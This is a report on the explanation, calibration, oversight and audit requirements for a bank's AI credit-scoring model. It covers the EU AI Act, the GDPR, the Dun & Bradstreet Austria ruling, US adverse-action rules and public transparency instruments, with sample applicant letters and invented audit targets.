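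Neither article sets a numerical target, and it is easy to verify the wrong thing when turning them into checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven of its checks for human agency and oversight are controls, including one that confirms an operator can take control at any time. A bank could pass that check even if no loan officer had overridden a score in three years, so it should also record how often officers override scores and what happens to the loans they approve against the model's recommendation.

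### When a displayed probability is right

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens. Of all the borrowers to whom it gives a 15% probability of default, about 15% should default. Suppose the bank checks 1,000 loans that it granted two years ago (all figures invented):

| Score | Loans | Average predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
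| Above 650 | 400 | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| 601–650 | 300 | 4% | 5% | 1 |
| 551–600 | 200 | 8% | 11% | 3 |
| 450–550 | 100 | 15% | 27% | 12 |

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, which averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the loans: 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1 percentage points. This average is small even though the gap is 12 points in the bottom row, where the officer spends her time. If the bank loses money on loans with a default probability above 20%, she will approve borrowers with a predicted probability of 15% when she should refuse them, because 27% of them default.

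A better criterion is therefore a maximum gap of three points in every score band. This is demanding but plausible. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports average errors of 0.2 to 0.5 points in one setting and 2.1 to 4.7 in another. The bank also needs enough loans to check the target. At a default rate of 15%, it takes about 550 loans to measure the rate to within three points, so the 100 borderline loans in the table are too few. Even with enough loans, the bank can check only those it granted. Below a score of 500, these went to applicants whom an officer approved despite the score, and who may well be better risks than those she refused.

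A displayed probability can also mislead because the raw output of a boosted-tree model may not be a usable probability. Tiwari trained his model to give extra weight to defaults, which are relatively rare, and this tends to inflate the predicted risk. On the 2018 loans, the average calibration error was 28.6 points. He then applied a standard correction, which fits a curve from raw outputs to actual default rates. This reduced the error to 5.9 points and lowered one applicant's probability from 90% to 61%. The correction doesn't change the order of the applicants, so a bank that checks only how well its model ranks people would not notice that the probabilities needed correcting.

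Calibration also degrades over time. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on loans from 2013 and applied them to loans from 2016. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, but the default rate in the data had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predicted probabilities were off by an average of seven or eight percentage points. Shifting all the predictions to match the new default rate removed most of the error. A bank couldn't have made this correction at the time, because it requires knowing how the 2016 loans turned out. It is also unclear whether borrowers really became riskier, since the dataset contains only loans with settled outcomes.

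A bank that knows the new default rate still has to decide how to adjust its predicted probabilities, and Tasche (2025) notes in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* that there may be more than one way to do it. Suppose the average probability has to rise from 10% to 15%. The bank could multiply every probability by 1.5, which turns 40% into 60%. Or it could multiply everyone's odds of default by a single factor, which turns 40% into a little over 50%. Both methods bring the average to 15%, but they give the officer quite different numbers for risky applicants. The bank should record which method it used, and the screen should show when the bank last checked the probabilities.

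A calibrated probability may still contain very little information. If 15% of all borrowers default, a screen that shows 15% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help its user tell borrowers apart. The corrected probabilities from Tiwari's model were only slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.127, compared with 0.133 for giving every borrower the average default rate. Calibration targets therefore need to be paired with a target for how well the model separates good risks from bad ones.

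### Do people use the probability correctly?

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, had 175 online participants play loan officers. For each of 20 past loans, participants rated how likely they were to approve it, saw a system's estimate of the probability of repayment, and could then change their rating. Calibrating the estimates didn't noticeably change how closely participants' decisions followed them or how much participants said they trusted the system. But the uncalibrated estimates were off by only 6.4 points on average, which is hard to notice in 20 loans, so the experiment doesn't show that a 12-point error in the borderline band would be harmless.

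Participants did follow the predictions more closely when the system adjusted the displayed numbers for how people perceive probabilities. People tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. If they treat 90% as though it were 80%, a system can display 90% when the true figure is 80%. The bank shouldn't copy this, because the number on the screen would be false, and an auditor who compared it with repayment records would rightly object. Following a model more closely also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. It would be more honest to write "about 15 in 100 borrowers like this default" and teach officers what it means.

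Training can work quickly. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answers to a simple visual question, along with its stated confidence, and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. When the AI was overconfident, people judged 55% of its answers correctly in the first ten of 50 rounds and 87% in the last ten. The experiment took about nine minutes. But when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants never properly adjusted.

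Participants found out immediately whether they were right, and the confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. A credit officer has neither advantage, and because she waits years to learn whether a borrower repaid, she will learn very little about the model's probabilities from ordinary experience. The bank can speed up this learning by giving new officers a few hundred closed loans with their original scores and revealing each outcome as soon as they have decided on that loan.

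Consumers may have no training and nobody to ask for help. A customer might use a bank's phone app to check whether he can afford a loan only once in five years. Even someone who uses a chatbot every day could become more comfortable with its mistakes unless he checks its answers. The AI Act also gives consumers less than it gives deployers. Someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes is not a deployer, so Article 13 does not entitle him to instructions for use.

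The bank can choose how actively to inform its officers, from giving them a manual to consult to giving them a course with a test at the end. For consumers, it has to rely on the app's design. The app should decline to answer when a customer's situation is outside its scope, because customers can't be expected to interpret a warning. The bank should test the app's wording on people who are seeing it for the first time, though it can fairly test officers after their training.

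The law's general duty to train staff has become weaker. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to *ensure* a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. Since July 2026 they only have to take measures to *support* its development, and they need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems.

### Too much information

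Showing all of this would crowd the screen with reasons, a probability, the date of the last check, warnings about unusual values and notes on what the reasons don't mean. An officer in a hurry might look only at the score, in which case the bank would have done better to show her less. More careful explanations are also longer. For the heart disease model, Günther and colleagues propose an "explanation card" with a chart for each feature, which shows the doctor how far the prediction could move if that feature changed. The charts are meant to prevent a serious misreading, because SHAP values can appear to rise with age even when raising a particular patient's age would lower the predicted risk. But Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the card is technical, and they leave it to future studies to test whether it reduces misinterpretation.

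It is best to present the information in layers. The officer's first screen could show the score, the probability, up to four reasons and any warning about this applicant. One click would take her to all 20 features and the results for similar applicants, and another to the full instructions for use. Layering is also a practical way to make the instructions concise and complete, as Article 13 requires.

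Layers can also hide important information. If the reasons for a score are unstable and the bank mentions this only on the second screen, nothing prompts the officer to look there. Anything about the case that could change her decision belongs on the first screen, at least as a short warning with a link. The bank can test this by mixing 50 applications that have something important on the second screen with ordinary ones. For example, the target might be that officers open the second screen in at least 45 of the 50, but in no more than a quarter of the ordinary cases. The upper limit matters because if officers open it every time, the first screen isn't helping them decide when to look further.

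Limits that apply to every applicant are better covered in training than in a notice on each application. For example, the model never uses information about job offers, but officers would stop noticing a notice about this within a week if it appeared on every application. Officers should also have a box to tick when the file contains relevant information that the model did not have.

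## Requirements for people affected by decisions and for the public

A rejected credit applicant sees only the bank's letter, not the credit officer's screen, and has to make sense of that letter without training and often without anyone to ask. It should tell the applicant that the bank used a scoring system, why the bank refused the application, what would have changed the result and how to contest it.

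Someone who has never applied for a loan has different questions: where banks use such systems, how well they work and who is responsible when they go wrong. Good letters to applicants don't answer these. If a bank refuses twice as many applicants from one district as from another, each refused applicant could get a clear and accurate letter about missed payments and debt, but no single letter would reveal the pattern. The Lamarr Institute notes in *Explanation good, all good* that discrimination by AI is hard to establish from individual cases. It therefore wants research institutes, anti-discrimination bodies and non-governmental organisations to have access to the data behind AI systems as well as to explanations.

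### The applicant's rights in the EU

An applicant in the EU can rely on the AI Act and on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

| Provision | When it applies | What he gets |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | He deals directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot | Notice |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | A high-risk system listed in Annex III makes a decision about him or helps to make it | Notice |
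| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer bases a decision on such a system's output, and the decision significantly affects him | On request, an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | A solely automated decision significantly affects him | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and likely consequences for him |

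Of the three AI Act provisions, only Article 50 clearly applies already, and it does little for the applicant. It requires the bank to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, normally by the start of the conversation, and would require it to tell callers if it analysed their voices for signs of stress. The chatbot notice doesn't cover the scoring model, because that model doesn't interact with the applicant. The European Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), but a bank could follow them without telling applicants about its credit scores.

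Article 26(11) closes this gap from 2 December 2027. It applies even when a system only assists with decisions, so the bank is still bound if an officer makes the final decision. A sentence on the application form would probably be enough, because the bank must tell people about the system but needn't give reasons for the decision.

Under Article 86, the applicant has to ask for the reasons, and the decision must affect him in a way that he considers harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights. He is then entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of what the AI system did in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Those elements can include information that was not given to the model. If the officer refused him partly because she couldn't verify his employer, a list of SHAP values would accurately explain the score but omit that reason for the refusal.

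It is unclear when this right starts. The amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, including Article 26(11), to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1, which doesn't apply yet. Article 86 therefore arguably has no effect until December 2027. The bank could start answering requests now, since it needs the same reasons for its officers anyway.

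The exemption for older systems with an unchanged design may also create a much longer gap. It covers "this Regulation" as a whole, which, taken literally, includes Article 86. If the bank's model qualified, even an applicant scored in 2030 might have no right to an explanation under the AI Act.

The GDPR has no such exception, but its right to an explanation covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on scores from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, weakens any argument by the bank that its decisions fall outside this right because its officers review applications. As Arthur Cox summarises the ruling in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

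The bank calculates its own scores, so the ruling doesn't fit its situation exactly. But if its officers uphold 98 of every 100 refusals that the score suggests (an invented figure), a court could easily conclude that the score determines the decision. The record of overrides that the bank should keep for oversight is also evidence about which law applies. If the officers exercise real judgement, the GDPR right may not apply, and Article 86 becomes the relevant one. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the two are meant to complement each other. The bank can't be sure which right a particular applicant has, so it should write one letter that satisfies both.

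### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The leading case on what such a letter must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Court recounts what happened when she tried to find out why.

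The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to tell her no more than it already had, which included that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency in October 2019. The agency still gave her no new information, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that she had already received enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what information counts as "meaningful".

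The Vienna court had another worry. The information CK received, including her score, showed very good credit standing. Yet the actual profiling had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. In this report's terms, the explanation had very low fidelity, and she had no means of checking it. An expert whom the court appointed thought the agency should hand over at least:

- the personal data it had used
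- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the information.

The Court of Justice took a different approach and held that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The GDPR gives people the right to express their view on an automated decision and to contest it, and they can't do that effectively if they don't understand the reasons for the decision.

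According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a person whose credit is assessed automatically must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The release says it "could" also be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. This would be a counterfactual explanation, which the release presents as one suitable method, not a general duty.

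"Actually applied" is a stricter standard than ISO/IEC's *justification*, which need not have played any part in the decision. A letter that gives debt as the reason for a refusal based on a postcode would not meet the stricter standard.

Under the ruling, a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also disallows an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An authority might, for example, let the bank withhold the exact parameters of its model from the applicant, but the bank would find it hard to justify keeping secret that a missed payment lowered his score.

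The duty in this case fell on the agency that calculated the score, but Article 86 places it on the deployer. A bank that buys its scores therefore needs a contract requiring the vendor to supply true reasons for each score. Otherwise, the bank may have to give applicants an explanation it cannot produce.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The regulation expressly treats two common answers as insufficient: that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, and that the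 refusal followed from the lender's internal policies. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

This right is in some ways better than the European ones because it applies whether a machine or a person made the decision, so nobody has to argue about how strongly an officer relied on a score. It is also narrower, because the lender doesn't have to mention that it used AI, say what would have changed the result or explain how a factor counted against the applicant. A stated reason such as "excessive obligations in relation to income" can be enough.

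The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has withdrawn some of its guidance on how these rules apply to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). A second circular (CFPB, 2023) said that lenders may not tick reasons on the bureau's sample form when none of them fits the case. Because the bureau has withdrawn guidance in bulk, a lender should check the second circular's current status before citing it.

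The withdrawal of the 2022 circular removes an interpretation but leaves the statute and Regulation B in place. A compliance manual that relies on the circular is out of date, but its instruction to give specific and accurate reasons is still correct.

### An adequate letter and an inadequate one

Both letters below are invented. They concern the applicant from the first section, who scored 485 when the bank normally refuses anyone below 500.

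| Adequate letter | Requirement it meets |
|---|---|
| "We used an AI system to calculate a credit score from 20 pieces of information about you." | Notice (Article 26(11)), although he should also have heard this when he applied |
| "Your score was 485, and we normally refuse applications below 500. A credit officer reviewed your file and found no reason to make an exception." | The system's role in the decision (Article 86) |
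| "The main reasons for your score were a missed credit card payment in January and debt payments that take up 30% of your income. Your short time at your current address mattered less." | Which data the bank used and how (GDPR); main elements of the decision (Article 86); specific principal reasons (Regulation B) |
| "With debt payments at 24% of your income and everything else unchanged, your score would have been 503." | The effect of different data, as the Court of Justice suggests |
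| "This is not a promise about a future application, because we update the system regularly." | No specific legal rule, but without it the previous sentence could mislead him |
| "The missed payment comes from a credit agency's records. If it is wrong, send us proof and we will correct it and recalculate your score." | Correction of inaccurate data (GDPR) |
| "You can send us your comments and ask another officer to reconsider the decision. You can also complain to the data protection authority or the financial supervisor." | Human review and the right to contest an automated decision (GDPR, Article 22); complaints under the AI Act (Article 85) |

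The letter covers all this about as briefly as possible. It leaves out the 15 points the applicant gained for his income because they would not help him contest the refusal. Applicants should be able to get the full list of 20 features, with their values, on request, because a value that looked harmless to the bank may be wrong.

| Inadequate letter | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "We assessed your application using state-of-the-art technology." | He can't tell that an AI system scored him, or what part the score played |
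| "We gave equal weight to your income, debts and payment history." | This is close to what CK heard. It doesn't connect his data to the refusal, and it is false about this model |
| "You did not reach the required score." | Regulation B rejects this as a reason |
| "In the interest of full transparency, we enclose all 500 decision trees." | It is neither concise nor intelligible |
| "You would have qualified if you were older." | He can't act on it |
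| "We cannot tell you more because our model is a trade secret." | The bank has to put that claim to an authority or a court |
| "Our decision is final." | If the decision is automated, he has a right to contest it |

The sentence about age is more complicated than the others. The Lamarr Institute, which also discusses credit, says that explanations should come with advice people can follow, and that advising someone to change his age makes no sense. That is right about advice, but if his age did lower his score, the bank should include that among its reasons, because he may have grounds to complain of discrimination. A bank that filters out everything an applicant can't change would remove the facts a lawyer would look for. The bank should give its reasons for the refusal separately from its suggestions about what to do next, and filter only the suggestions.

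Advice that looks feasible can still be impossible for some people to follow. The Lamarr Institute points out that whether someone can negotiate a higher salary depends on their job. It also proposes an interactive form in which people change the inputs and see how the result changes. This would let the applicant look for a change that suits him, which he can't do with a letter that gives a single counterfactual. Counterfactuals also have technical problems, which depend on how the bank computes them.

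The bank can set criteria for the letter, as it does for the officer's screen. For example, it could give 50 people who have never worked in lending the letter and a short description of the applicant's finances that shows no missed payment. At least 45 should name the main reason for the refusal, and at least 40 should notice that the missed payment in the letter is an error and know where to send the correction. (These targets are invented.) The second target matters more, because understanding a false record doesn't help an applicant who doesn't challenge it.

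### Public registers

The EU tells the public where high-risk AI systems exist mainly through a database. Under Article 49 of the AI Act, the provider of a system listed in Annex III must register itself and the system before putting it on the market or into service. Public authorities that use such a system must also register their use, and they may not use one that is missing from the database.

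Private deployers have no such duty, so the public can learn little from the database about how banks use AI. Our bank has to register as the provider of its own model, but if a vendor sold one scoring model to 30 banks, the database would list the vendor but not the banks. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see. The start date is also uncertain, as it is for Article 86, because the postponement covers the rules on which systems are high-risk but not Article 49 itself.

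The database is useful partly because it also covers systems that escape the main rules. A provider that concludes its system falls under an Annex III heading but is not high-risk, for instance because it poses no significant risk of harm, must still register it. The European Parliament and Council shortened the required entry in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) but kept the duty, which they consider crucial for "public accountability". Outsiders can at least see who has claimed the exemption and ask whether the claim is plausible.

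From December 2027, the AI Act will also require a deployer, such as a bank, to assess a credit-scoring system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, what harm could result and how complaints will work. The deployer must send the results to its supervisor but doesn't have to publish them. The results would interest the public, and the bank could publish a summary at little extra cost.

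The United Kingdom's register focuses on government. Public bodies use a template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to describe algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with people. The first part of the template is a plain summary for general readers. The second gives details such as who owns the tool, how it fits into the decision, what data it uses, what the risks are and how people can appeal. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than statute.

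Compliance was slow at first. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), reported that only 33 records were public in January 2025, about a year after the government announced the requirement. Those records could cover nearly all the tools departments were using or a small fraction, and the register alone isn't enough to tell which. It would therefore be useful to require a second source to compare any register with, such as procurement contracts. An auditor could sample 50 contracts for AI tools and check how many have an entry in the register.

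### Safety reports and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Some US states require developers of the most powerful general AI models to publish safety documents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and places its main duties on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and how outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets but must describe and justify the redactions. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025.

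The bank's customers would learn very little about credit scoring from these reports. Under the law, "catastrophic" covers such things as help with weapons of mass destruction, but not a model's unfair treatment of borrowers. The compute threshold also excludes capable models that developers train with less compute.

A dispute about compliance arose within weeks. In February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own published framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework. The group could make the accusation only because the framework was public. The dispute also showed that the wording matters, since it is harder to show that a developer has broken a vaguer framework.

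Foundation models are large general models on which others build products. The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares what their developers disclose, whether or not a law requires it. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) started it with 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a developer gets one point for each indicator that its disclosures satisfy. The indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its capabilities and risks; and what happens after release, such as usage policies and effects on users.

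| Edition | Developers | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 |

In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models after release.

The 18-point fall is worrying, but it probably overstates how much more secretive developers became. The researchers changed the indicators for 2025 and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Harder indicators and a different group of companies can both lower the average even if no company discloses less. Measuring the change in behaviour would require scoring the same companies on the same indicators in both years. The low 2025 average is more informative than the fall because it doesn't depend on a comparison between editions.

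The index also measures only whether information is available, so a developer that discloses poor testing can earn a point that one with excellent but secret testing can't. The ranking therefore doesn't show which model is safest.

A member of the public would learn little about our bank from any of these instruments. The bank could fill the gap by publishing a page each year that lists the decisions the score affects, the number of people scored, the share refused, the predicted and actual default rates, the differences in refusal rates between groups, and the executive responsible. The page should also include the number of refusals the bank reversed after a complaint.

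### Does disclosure make anyone accountable?

In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue that disclosure is often a poor way to achieve accountability. They find that many people who call for transparency assume that anyone who can see inside a system will understand it and then be able to govern it. But an organisation can publish so much that nobody finds the important part. Even if someone does, the organisation doesn't have to change anything unless that person has power over it. Transparency can also shift the work onto individuals, who are expected to read the disclosures and protect themselves.

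They also object to the idea of looking *inside* an algorithm. A system consists of people and institutions as well as code, and it changes over time. At our bank, an outsider could study all 500 trees without learning that officers almost never override the score or that managers chose the threshold of 500. The bank might also retrain the model before she finished.

The case for disclosure is that people can't contest what they don't know about. CK's story supports this, because the contradiction between her supposedly good credit standing and her refusal came to light only through the information she had obtained. But it also supports Ananny and Crawford's argument that information is not enough by itself. CK also needed a data protection authority, several courts and a legal right to an explanation. Most people would not go that far over a €10 phone contract, and more than five years after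 winning in Austria she was still trying to get the explanation.

So the objection is strongest against disclosure addressed to nobody in particular. The Foundation Model Transparency Index relies largely on reputation to motivate developers, and the average score of 40 suggests that reputation is a weak incentive for many of them. The objection is much weaker against giving reasons to an applicant who can demand a review, because that disclosure is part of a procedure that can change the outcome.

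For everything it plans to disclose, the bank should therefore ask who could act on the information and what the bank would then have to do. An applicant who receives the letter can dispute a fact, and the bank must check it and recalculate. For the yearly page, the rule might be that a consumer organisation can question a difference in refusal rates and the bank must reply publicly within 60 days. The bank should then count the complaints and the refusals it reverses. If 400 applicants complain in a year and the bank reverses none of its refusals, it is very likely that the letters give people nothing to contest or that the officers who review complaints simply confirm the score, although the model could conceivably be perfect.

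## Requirements for expert examiners and auditors

The applicant who receives the bank's letter has to take most of it on trust. He can't check that the model really used the stated reasons, or that it treats other people in the same way. Somebody with technical skill has to check for him: the bank's own developers, the outside auditor, the financial supervisor or, after something has gone wrong, an investigator. These experts need to be able to do four things:

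- *Check that outputs are plausible.* The auditor might raise the debt of 1,000 applicants in small steps and see whether any scores go up. A model that rewards extra debt isn't necessarily wrong, but somebody at the bank should be able to say why it does.
- *Find systematic weaknesses.* The nurse who lost 60 points because her hospital kept moving her between staff flats could be a one-off. The auditor needs to pull up every similar application and see whether the model also underrates soldiers and seasonal workers.
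- *Trace an incident.* If the bank refuses 40 people in one afternoon who would normally pass, the cause could be a faulty data feed, a new version of the model or a changed threshold.
- *Reproduce a result.* If she puts the applicant's 20 values into the version that scored him in March, she should get 485 again.

### Criteria for inspection tools

Experts use many of the same explanation methods as credit officers, along with more technical tools, such as software that groups similar errors. These tools need criteria too. The targets here are invented:

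| Property | Example target |
|---|---|
| Scope: which parts of the system the tool covers | The model, the threshold of 500 and any fixed rules around them |
| Breadth: how many outputs it can explain | Every refusal, and one approval in 20 |
| Depth: how far inside the model it reaches | The final score and the contribution of any single tree |
| Time allowed | One decision within a minute, a full year of decisions overnight |
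| Stability | For nearly identical applicants with similar scores, no feature's contribution differs by more than five points in 95% of pairs |
| Fidelity | The score that the explanation implies is within five points of the real one in 99% of cases |
| Stated uncertainty | Each contribution comes with a margin, such as −35 ± 4 |
| Comprehensibility to experts | Eight of ten auditors who are new to the tool describe its output correctly |

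Some explanation methods use a simple formula to approximate the model for cases close to one applicant's. If the formula gives him a score of 510 when the model gives him 485, it describes a slightly different model. The fidelity target limits this difference, but a small difference is only a minimum requirement. SHAP values add up to the right score by construction, even if they attribute it to the wrong features, so the bank also needs tests that change the inputs or the model.

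It also helps auditors to check whether explanations get worse when the model is less certain. For example, blurring a picture should lower an image recognition model's confidence and weaken the pattern of pixels that the explanation highlights. For the credit model, confidence is easy to confuse with the probability of default, but a prediction of 15% can be very well supported or little more than a guess. One way to tell is to train the model 20 times on different samples of the same loans and see how much an applicant's score varies. If the explanations are also less accurate for applicants whose scores vary a lot, the auditor knows which explanations to distrust. If they look equally clear for every applicant, she needs another way to identify the unreliable ones.

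Numerical targets are preferable here too. Where a property is hard to set a target for, such as whether the software's groups of errors mean anything to a lender, the bank should record why it has none. It should also ask people who know lending to help choose the criteria, since a developer may not notice that an explanation makes no financial sense.

These targets can also conflict. More precise attributions usually take longer to compute, so achieving a margin of ±4 for every refusal may take more than one night.

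Finally, the bank should test the tools on the whole system. Suppose its software refuses anyone with an open insolvency, whatever their score. A tool that covers only the model will show the auditor a score of 640 and a list of reasons in the applicant's favour, but it won't explain why the bank refused the application.

### What the bank has to keep

Even the best tools are useless if the evidence is gone. Auditability depends mostly on dull decisions about storage, which the bank has to make before anyone complains:

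| What the bank keeps | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Training and test data for each version of the model, with sources and dates | The auditor can't tell whether the model learned from faulty records |
| The model's parameters and the settings used in training | She can't recalculate old scores or repeat the training |
| Exact versions of all software | A newer version may treat a missing value differently and change the score |
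| A description of the components and how they exchange data | She blames the model for an error that arose on the way to it |
| Inputs as the model received them | The file shows an income of €2,400, and nobody can tell that the model received 24,000 |
| Outputs, including the reasons on the officer's screen | She can't tell what the officer knew when she decided |
| Random seeds | She can't reproduce results that depend on chance |
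| Applicants' questions and the bank's answers | She can't check whether the bank gave an applicant the true reasons |

A random seed is the number from which software generates its "random" choices, so the same seed produces the same choices. The boosted-tree model makes no random choices when it scores an application, so the auditor can recalculate the score of 485 without a seed. But training software often picks a random subset of loans for each tree, and some explanation methods use a random sample of cases. An auditor without the seeds might therefore reproduce the score but get −31 for debt where the officer saw −35.

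### Three criteria for the auditor

The bank can turn all this into tests that the auditor carries out herself. These targets are also invented.

**Reproducing scores.** The auditor picks 200 decisions at random from the past five years. Using only the archive and its written instructions, she must get the original score in all 200 cases within two working days. The calculation involves no chance, so a single mismatch means that something is missing from the archive or that someone has changed it. If all 200 match, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the archived scores can't be reproduced. She works without the developers' help because they may have left by the time of a real dispute.

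**Finding weaknesses.** The bank's developers make ten copies of the model and plant a different fault in each, such as a 50-point penalty for applicants who are paid once a year. Planting the faults makes it easier to tell whether an inspection tool works, because the developers know what there is to find. The auditor has five days to find at least eight of the faults. The target is below ten because some faults will affect very few people. She also inspects two copies without a planted fault, and should not report one in either.

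To test whether an auditor can trace an incident, the bank takes a test copy of the system and doubles the number of missed payments for all applications that arrive during a one-hour period. The auditor gets one applicant's complaint and has until the end of the next working day to identify the cause and at least 99% of the affected applications. The deadline is short because a bank with 1,000 applications a month decides about 50 more each working day. The auditor must find nearly all the affected applications because most of the people affected would never complain themselves.

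### Documentation, logs and official access under the AI Act

The Act's requirements for records are less demanding than the list above. Under Article 11, the bank must draw up technical documentation before it puts a high-risk system into service, and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions
- its general logic, what the provider designed it to optimise, and the main design choices with the reasons for them
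- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
- test procedures and results, with logs and with reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- accuracy for particular groups of people, foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of discrimination
- changes over the system's lifetime, and the plan for monitoring it in use

The auditor would learn a great deal about the model from the documentation required under Annex IV. She couldn't use it to recalculate a score, because the requirement is for descriptions of the data and the algorithm, and a bank can supply these without keeping copies of either.

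Article 12 also requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help to identify risks and significant changes, and support monitoring. The Act lists required contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. It does not specify whether the log for a credit score must contain the applicant's 20 values.

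Buscemi and colleagues treat documentation and record keeping as separate requirements. This distinction is useful for the bank too, because the documentation describes how the system is supposed to work and the logs record what it did.

Under the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system enters service, but must keep the logs for only six months unless their purpose or another law calls for longer. If a bank refuses an applicant in March and he complains in late September, the log of the decision may already be gone. Financial services law requires banks to keep both as part of their records and may set longer periods, so the bank shouldn't rely on the six-month period.

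Under Article 74, the authority responsible for a bank's credit model is normally the financial supervisor. It gets "full access", including remotely, to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as it needs them for its tasks. It can demand the source code only with a reasoned request, only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and only after checks based on the data and documentation have failed to settle the matter.

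For the bank's model, source code might not help much, because the scoring rules are in the parameters. Elsewhere the Act mentions access to an AI system's trained models, "including its relevant parameters", which suggests that "source code" doesn't cover them. This gap may matter little in practice, since the supervisor also keeps its general powers under EU product law.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can get the documentation through the supervisor. If the documentation isn't enough to show whether the bank has discriminated, they can ask the supervisor to organise a technical test.

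The Act gives no such rights to an outside auditor the bank hires, so her access depends on her contract. The Act doesn't require the bank to hire an auditor either. For most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider checks its own compliance before launch.

The European Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, such as the language model that might run the bank's customer chatbot. It can demand documents and other information from the model's provider. If these aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a Europe-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Depending on what it finds, it can ask the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses access risks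 a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

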